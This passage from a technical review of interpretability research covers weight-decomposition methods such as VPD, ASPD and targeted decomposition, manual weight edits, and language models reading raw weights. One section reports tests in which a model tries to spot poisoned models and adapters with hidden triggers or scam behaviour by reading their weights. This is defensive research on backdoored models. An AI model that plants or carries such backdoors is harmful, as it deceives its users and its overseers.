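where $u_o$ is the unembedding direction of the token "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This removes the old write vector and puts a vector of length $\alpha$ in its place, pointing away from "o". The minus sign is there because the subcomponent reads a negative value on emoticons. If it reads −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the new piece adds 6 units of the "o" direction to the residual stream.

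The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that freezes a matrix and trains a low-rank addition to it. They trained LoRA on 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on general text wherever the subcomponent is not needed.

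| LoRA training set | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
| 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

With fewer than a thousand short examples, ordinary fine-tuning beat the edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say that "the example is cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The evaluation also measures the probability of "o" only where the edited subcomponent is active, so it doesn't show what happens to emoticons handled by the other five.

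The comparison may also slightly favour LoRA, because the researchers used the subcomponent's own importance to find the training examples. Without the decomposition, they would have had to label the emoticons another way. That would be easy, but labelling a behaviour such as deception might not be. They see more promise in editing subcomponents where labelled data is scarce, or where it is useful to know what an edit does. They also used the first editing technique they tried. The new write vector passes through one more layer before the output, and a direction that interferes less with that layer might cause fewer side effects. Another option is to train a LoRA whose read or write directions come from chosen subcomponents.

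### Language models that read raw weights

Besides decomposition, another way to make weights readable is to print them as text and ask a language model what they do. This approach attracted a lot of attention in November 2026. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT tried it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

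*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the post's eight experiments. Astra correctly named the games that four small networks had learned to play. It read the middle blocks of three small language models, with their embeddings removed, and identified the language of the training text and the attention heads that copy earlier text. It could not tell from weights alone which of two versions of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 was sycophantic, but it succeeded once it could inspect attention patterns on prompts it had written. Astra also repaired a network that drove a simulated car and wrote working game-playing networks from scratch.

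In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated several of these experiments in three days. Astra again named the game correctly in 12 of 12 attempts, and did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. But each input in these networks corresponds to one kind of object on one square of the board, so the sizes of the first layer's weights form a map of the game that a person can recognise too.

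They therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. Astra usually figured out where things were on the board but not how the game worked. In a Whac-A-Mole game, it found all nine holes and named the game but thought the agent caught moles by stepping on them. In another game, it did not notice that a spaceship was firing the objects the agent had to avoid. In one of three attempts at a shooting game, it did infer an unusual rule. It saw that the agent never left its row and concluded that "up" and "down" must fire shots.

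The same team tested whether Astra could find a tampered language model by reading its weights without running any code. Each test had two candidates, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What Astra had to find | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
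| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 answers right about 17 per cent of the time, so only the results for the model poisoned throughout training and for the lying or scamming adapters are convincing. Astra never identified the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. Its evidence against the model poisoned throughout training was that some rare tokens had trained embeddings. These probably came from the gibberish in the poisoned examples, not from the trigger.

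Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added more controls. When given the embeddings, Claude identified the sycophantic Gemma model from its weights in 6 of 6 runs, but it named "English" as the training language in all 15 runs on models trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters. Network size also seems to be a limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites Liu and Yang's finding that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. A single MLP subcomponent in the four-layer model has more weights than that.

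Direct reading doesn't require running a decomposition and gives an answer in words, but it doesn't test whether that answer is complete. The worst-case masks at least showed how much the six-part pronoun circuit left out. Goworek and colleagues suggest testing interpretability methods, which would include decomposition, on networks that Astra writes, since their mechanisms are known. Astra's network for the game Breakout uses only 815 of 20,486 weights, and two language models independently translated it into Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. But such networks are more like compiled programs than trained networks, so success on them might not carry over to ordinary trained networks.

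### Three repairs for one fault

In the MIT post, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could use up to 50 forward passes and no gradients. It traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write, and subtracted multiples of that direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix. This is a rank-one change to each matrix, like the emoticon edit. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

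Astra may not have found the mechanism behind the loops. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent by changing only the output end of the model. It rescaled the final normalisation, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and adjusted the token scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Rescaling alone raised the score to between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes a third repair, found by gradient descent, which changes at most a few thousand weights in the first three layers and adds a nearly constant vector. The directions it writes are almost perpendicular to the one Astra removed. In the paper's own tests, with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Astra's edit rarely ended the loops.

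Three different edits can therefore reduce the same fault, and a better score doesn't show which of them, if any, changed its cause. Similarly, the emoticon edit shows that a subcomponent reads something specific to emoticons, since giving it a new write vector changes the intended predictions, but it doesn't show what made the original model predict a smile or a frown.

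## Decomposing the weights of large pretrained models

VPD's developers called weight decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" in a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) in May 2026. Elsewhere they are more cautious. Goodfire thinks the technique will probably need more work before it suits larger models, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect scaling to reveal new problems. They had decomposed 28 million weights, while the language models most people use have billions.

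Tests by other researchers support the cautious view. Yan and colleagues had already found VPD's original objective too inaccurate in single-matrix tests, and a University of Florida group has since found VPD's components barely interpretable in two larger models. The group's own method does much better on the same tests but drops two of the requirements that distinguish weight decomposition from dictionary learning.

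### The cost of a larger run

Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate the compute needed for a decomposition by counting arithmetic operations. Each training step needs a forward pass through the original model, a forward and a backward pass through the importance network, and a forward and a backward pass through the masked model for every reconstruction loss. The steps of the adversarial search add to this total. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

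Per token, a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs takes $2\, d_{\text{in}} d_{\text{out}}$ operations, and $C$ subcomponents take

$$2C\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

For an MLP matrix in the four-layer model, the decomposed version takes as much compute to run as the original when it has 614 subcomponents, and five times as much when it has 3,072.

Training the importance network takes even more computation. By the same count, it takes over 20 times as many operations per token as a forward pass through the four-layer model. The network also needs one output for every subcomponent. Cao and colleagues, the Florida group, used 442,368 components for GPT-2 small. With that many, the last layer of an importance network as wide as VPD's would have 906 million weights, compared with 85 million in the matrices it helps to decompose.

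In *SVD and VPD*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) tried VPD on ten MLP matrices of a 13-billion-parameter model, with 128 subcomponents per matrix. The run stopped after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps because of the cost. In some matrices the number of active subcomponents fell from about 60 per token to between 2 and 5, but in two others it rose to 78 and 93.

The blog post interprets the high counts as a sign that training built a complicated mechanism into those layers. A simpler explanation is that 128 pieces are too few. An output matrix of this model can have a rank of up to 5,120, and VPD has to treat anything the pieces don't capture as removable, so some matrices may need nearly all of the pieces. The low counts are ambiguous too, since those matrices might barely matter to the model's output. An unfinished, unreviewed run by one person is weak evidence about whether VPD works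 at this size, but it does show that cost is a practical obstacle.

### One sparse code for features and components

Cao and colleagues published Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) in September 2026. They argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the model's activations can help choose among them. They also see a problem in how VPD learns, because much of its training signal comes from the model's final predictions and has to travel back through every later layer. ASPD instead trains its components on the output of the matrix itself.

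Ideally, each weight component would read or write only a few activation features. To check this directly, one would have to remove every feature and every component in turn and see what changed. With 36,864 of each, that is about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids the problem by giving each component its own feature. For every token, it does the following:

1. An encoder takes in the residual stream $r$ and produces a sparse code $s$, with 32 latents on for an average token.
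2. A decoder rebuilds $r$ from the code, as in a sparse autoencoder.
3. Each latent that is on switches on the weight component with the same number. That component reads the matrix's input $x$ and writes to its output.

$$s = \text{BatchTopK}(\text{Enc}(r)), \qquad \hat{r} = \text{Dec}(s), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{c:\, s_c > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|Wx - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, \|r - \hat{r}\|^2$$

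The code only determines whether a component is on. For example, the 2×2 matrix from the start of the report splits into pieces A and B. On the input (3, 1), A writes (8, 4) and B writes (2, −2), so the correct output is (10, 2). If only A's latent is on, the output is (8, 4) and the squared error is 8, whether the latent's strength is 0.5 or 50.

A component and its feature are always active together, so a description of when the feature occurs also describes when the component is used. But the loss doesn't require $v_c$ to point along the feature's direction, so the component could read something else that tends to be present on the same tokens.

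For most matrices, ASPD's encoder reads the residual stream before the matrix acts. For attention output matrices, it reads the stream after the attention block has added its result, so it can choose components partly based on the output they are supposed to reproduce. SPD and VPD have a similar risk, since their importance networks could do some of the computation, but they guard against it with random or adversarial masks, while ASPD has no such safeguard.

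### Tests on three models

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder trained to reproduce a single matrix. They used the first MLP input matrix of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix from the middle of Qwen-3-8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens, with 24,576 components for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two models.

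They measured interpretability with an intruder test, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. But a decomposition could do well on this test even if all its components responded to the same thing. So they also measured the overlap between pairs of components, dividing the number of token types that activate both by the number that activate either. For example, if one component is active on "he", "she" and "it" and another on "she", "it" and "they", the overlap is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

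Two further tests used a separate sparse autoencoder, trained on the output of the matrix. To test whether a component's effect on the output matches its label, the judge compared the texts that activate the component with those that activate the output feature it affects most. The match score is the judge's rating, from 1 to 3, minus the rating for random pairs. To test editing, Cao and colleagues chose an output feature, subtracted the components that most affect that feature from the matrix, and measured what share of the resulting change was in that feature. They divided this share by the share for randomly chosen components.

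| Measure | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score (chance is 0.20) | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Intruder score | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Intruder score | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Overlap | Qwen-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
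| Meaning match (chance is 0) | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Meaning match | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Meaning match | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Edit accuracy (random edit is 1) | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Edit accuracy | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Edit accuracy | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD clearly beats VPD on the two larger models. Its advantage over the transcoder is much less consistent. ASPD and the transcoder are about equal on meaning match, and on Qwen the gap in their intruder scores is within the margin of error.

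The editing results are weaker than they appear. On Qwen, only 5.3 per cent of the change from an ASPD edit fell on the chosen feature, compared with 5.0 per cent for the transcoder and 2.0 per cent for VPD. ASPD and the transcoder therefore edit the chosen feature about equally precisely, and most of the difference between them in the table comes from their random edits.

The test also measures changes only on tokens where the chosen feature is present, which is a serious gap for ASPD. During training, a component writes only when its latent is on. But subtracting $u_c v_c^\top$ from the weight matrix changes the output on every token whose activation has a nonzero dot product with $v_c$, whether or not the latent is on. The score does not capture any damage this does to other text.

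### How VPD was tuned for these tests

Cao and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. They used the same VPD loss coefficients on all three models and do not report a search for better ones. This puts VPD at a disadvantage because its importance coefficient usually needs adjusting for a new model. A coefficient that was too low could explain the overlap of 0.44 on Gemma.

They tried several remedies. In one, the coefficient changed during training to bring the number of active components close to 32. VPD's intruder score was then 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, slightly lower than before. They also counted a component as active only when its importance was above 0.1, the cutoff that had helped VPD on the four-layer model. This raised the score to 0.53 on GPT-2, practically the same as the transcoder's, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen.

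VPD's best results on the larger models, 0.38 and 0.34, came from combining that cutoff with the adaptive coefficient and ASPD's loss on the matrix's own output. Local training therefore seems to help, but it can't explain most of ASPD's lead.

Testing VPD on a single matrix may put it at a disadvantage. If the rest of a deep model stays intact, removing parts of one matrix may hardly change the predictions, which gives VPD little to learn from. A well-tuned run on every matrix could turn out better, but it would take much more compute. For now, applying VPD with its usual losses to a matrix in a model of this size will probably give components that are hard to interpret, so calling the method "more-or-less ready" looks premature.

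### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components per matrix. About 32 components per matrix are active on each token, or about 2,304 in total. VPD needed 205 for the four-layer model, which has a third as many matrices.

The query, key and value matrices of a layer share one code, and the remaining three matrices share another. Component 101 of a layer's query matrix is therefore active on exactly the same tokens as component 101 of its key matrix. The 442,368 components have only 147,456 separate activation patterns, so similar labels in matrices that share a code are not independent findings.

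To find out how components work together, Cao and colleagues score each pair by how much the first writes when the second is on, and how well the direction it writes matches the direction the second reads:

$$\text{Interact}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[g_{c_2}\, g_{c_1} (v_{c_1} \cdot x)\right] (u_{c_1} \cdot v_{c_2})$$

where $g$ is 1 for a component that is on and 0 otherwise. In one MLP, for instance, a component for NBC, ABC and Fox interacts strongly with a component for news in general.

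Their main case study is a well-known test of circuit analysis. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads are involved. ASPD adds a description of what these heads read and write. (Head 5.5 is head 5 of layer 5, counting from 0.)

| Head | What it does | Components that ASPD finds |
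|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Attends from the second "John" to the first | Writes a signal for repeated names |
| 4.11 | Attends from "went" to "John" | Writes a signal for tokens that follow a name |
| 5.5 | Attends from the second "John" to "went" | Matches names with tokens that follow a name |
| 8.6 | Attends from "to" to the second "John" | Reads names, more strongly when they are repeated |
| 9.6 | Attends from "to" to "Mary" | Reads femaleness, promotes female names and suppresses male ones |

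The outputs of heads 3.0 and 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to the components that head 8.6 reads. Head 8.6 in turn affects the queries of head 9.6, which steers attention away from the repeated name.

Cao and colleagues tested part of this account by editing the weights. When they removed a query component that responds to prepositions and a key component that responds to names from head 8.6, attention from "to" to the second "John" fell sharply. This is good evidence that the pair helps direct the head's attention. However, they measured only the attention pattern, not whether the model predicted "Mary" or "John".

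The components are also less specific than the task requires. Both "and" and "went" follow a name in this sentence, so a signal for tokens that follow a name can't explain why head 5.5 picks out the word after "John". Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary" in head 9.6 either. The head's bias toward female names helps here, but it wouldn't explain how the model chooses between two female names. They think more components per matrix might reveal finer mechanisms. But they also found many components for tokens that follow a name, only a few of which seemed to matter, and they suspect feature splitting.

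The case study traces a known circuit on one prompt. It shows that ASPD can add detail to an existing account of attention heads. Finding an unknown circuit among 442,368 components would be a harder test.

### A transcoder as a weight decomposition

Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Remove the loss on the residual stream, let the encoder read the matrix's own input, and use each component's read direction to decide whether it is on. The output becomes

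$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c:\, v_c \cdot x > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c = \sum_c \text{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

which is a transcoder without its biases. (The transcoder in the tests used BatchTopK instead of ReLU.)

This works because ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the output doesn't have to stay the same when unneeded components are partly or wholly restored. That raises the question of what still separates weight decomposition from dictionary learning.

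Cao and colleagues treat the two as versions of one problem. They want to represent the computation that a matrix performs on real activations, and to describe each part by what it reads, what it writes and when it is active. A transcoder fitted to a single matrix does this. One benefit is that advances in dictionary learning also apply to decomposing weights. For example, ASPD already uses a nested dictionary, and Cao and colleagues suggest combining ASPD with methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

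Bushnaq and colleagues instead hold that a component must meet the two missing requirements to be part of the model rather than part of an imitation. The earlier split of the 2×2 identity matrix into eight directions illustrates the dispute. For an input along one of these directions, the matching piece alone gives the right output, so ASPD's output loss would be zero. The split fails under VPD because restoring the other pieces can change that output.

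Cao and colleagues tried adding the two requirements to their transcoder. Requiring the components to sum to the matrix lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. When they instead trained with random removals, the scores fell to 0.18 and 0.22, about chance. The edits generally became less accurate too. Cao and colleagues still think robustness to removal is valuable, because it should make components easier to edit independently and discourage splitting, but they leave it to future work.

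These results could mean that the requirements are too strict for large models, or that the transcoder was interpretable partly because it could depart from the original weights. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used a simple form of random removal and no adversarial search.

Which definition is better depends on what the components are for. A transcoder or ASPD may be enough to describe what a matrix does on ordinary text. Editing the weights also requires knowing what a component contributes on all other text, and only the stricter definition addresses that.

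### Decomposing only what some texts need

Another way to lower the cost is to keep VPD's requirements but explain less of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested decomposing a model for only a subset of its data, and Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a method for this in July 2026, called targeted parameter decomposition. (Sharkey is also one of the developers of VPD, so this is not an independent test.)

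Running an ordinary decomposition on a few texts is not enough. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* reports such a run on two sentences in GPT-2 small. A few texts use only some of a weight matrix's input directions, and the components can behave arbitrarily in the others. Removing a component might then damage the model's output on unrelated text.

Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of data, the target texts and a sample of general text. Each matrix has some rank-one subcomponents and one unrestricted component for everything else:

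$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Big(W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big)$$

On target texts, an adversary can remove any part of the unrestricted component, so the subcomponents have to account for the output without it. On general text, the unrestricted component always stays in place. Training penalises the use of subcomponents on both kinds of text, which pushes any mechanism that isn't needed for the target texts into the unrestricted component.

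Vigouroux and Sharkey used this method on the four-layer model to find the weights needed for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7 per cent as much computation. Some of the reduction in computation comes from a smaller importance network and fewer training tokens, so it's hard to tell how much comes from the narrower target.

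With only those subcomponents, the model still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On other languages the divergence was at least 2, and on English text the model often just repeated "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. For example, one was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it affected only CSS.

The most convincing experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings and two target prompts: "import numpy as", which programmers complete with "np", and "import pandas as", which they complete with "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to either prompt erased that prompt's completion and left other predictions almost unchanged.

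Vigouroux and Sharkey then chose two pairs of subcomponents and exchanged what they write:

$$u_{\text{np}} v_{\text{numpy}}^\top + u_{\text{pd}} v_{\text{pandas}}^\top \;\longrightarrow\; u_{\text{pd}} v_{\text{numpy}}^\top + u_{\text{np}} v_{\text{pandas}}^\top$$

after rescaling the write vectors. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed, including places where it predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons. These were the only two pairs they tried. Training does not reward this kind of exchange, so its success is good evidence that the subcomponents really connect each input to its output. When they ran an ordinary decomposition on the same two prompts, removing any of its subcomponents did heavy damage to other text.

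Targeted subcomponents can be coarser than those from a full decomposition. On the four-layer model, targeting the two import prompts gave 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 for the same inputs. If two mechanisms always occur together in the target texts, the method may merge them. Memorised one-token completions are easy to edit, but Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder.

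Redundancy could be a bigger problem for anyone removing knowledge from a model. If a model stores something twice, one copy may be enough to reproduce its output, and the penalty on subcomponents favours leaving the other copy in the unrestricted component. In a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate layers, the decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. To look for hidden copies, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each subcomponent both from the full model and from the small circuit on its own. Less damage in the full model suggests that a hidden copy took over. The test found no clear sign of hidden copies for the import prompts, but some for CSS. Deleting every listed CSS subcomponent might therefore leave some of the model's knowledge of CSS intact.
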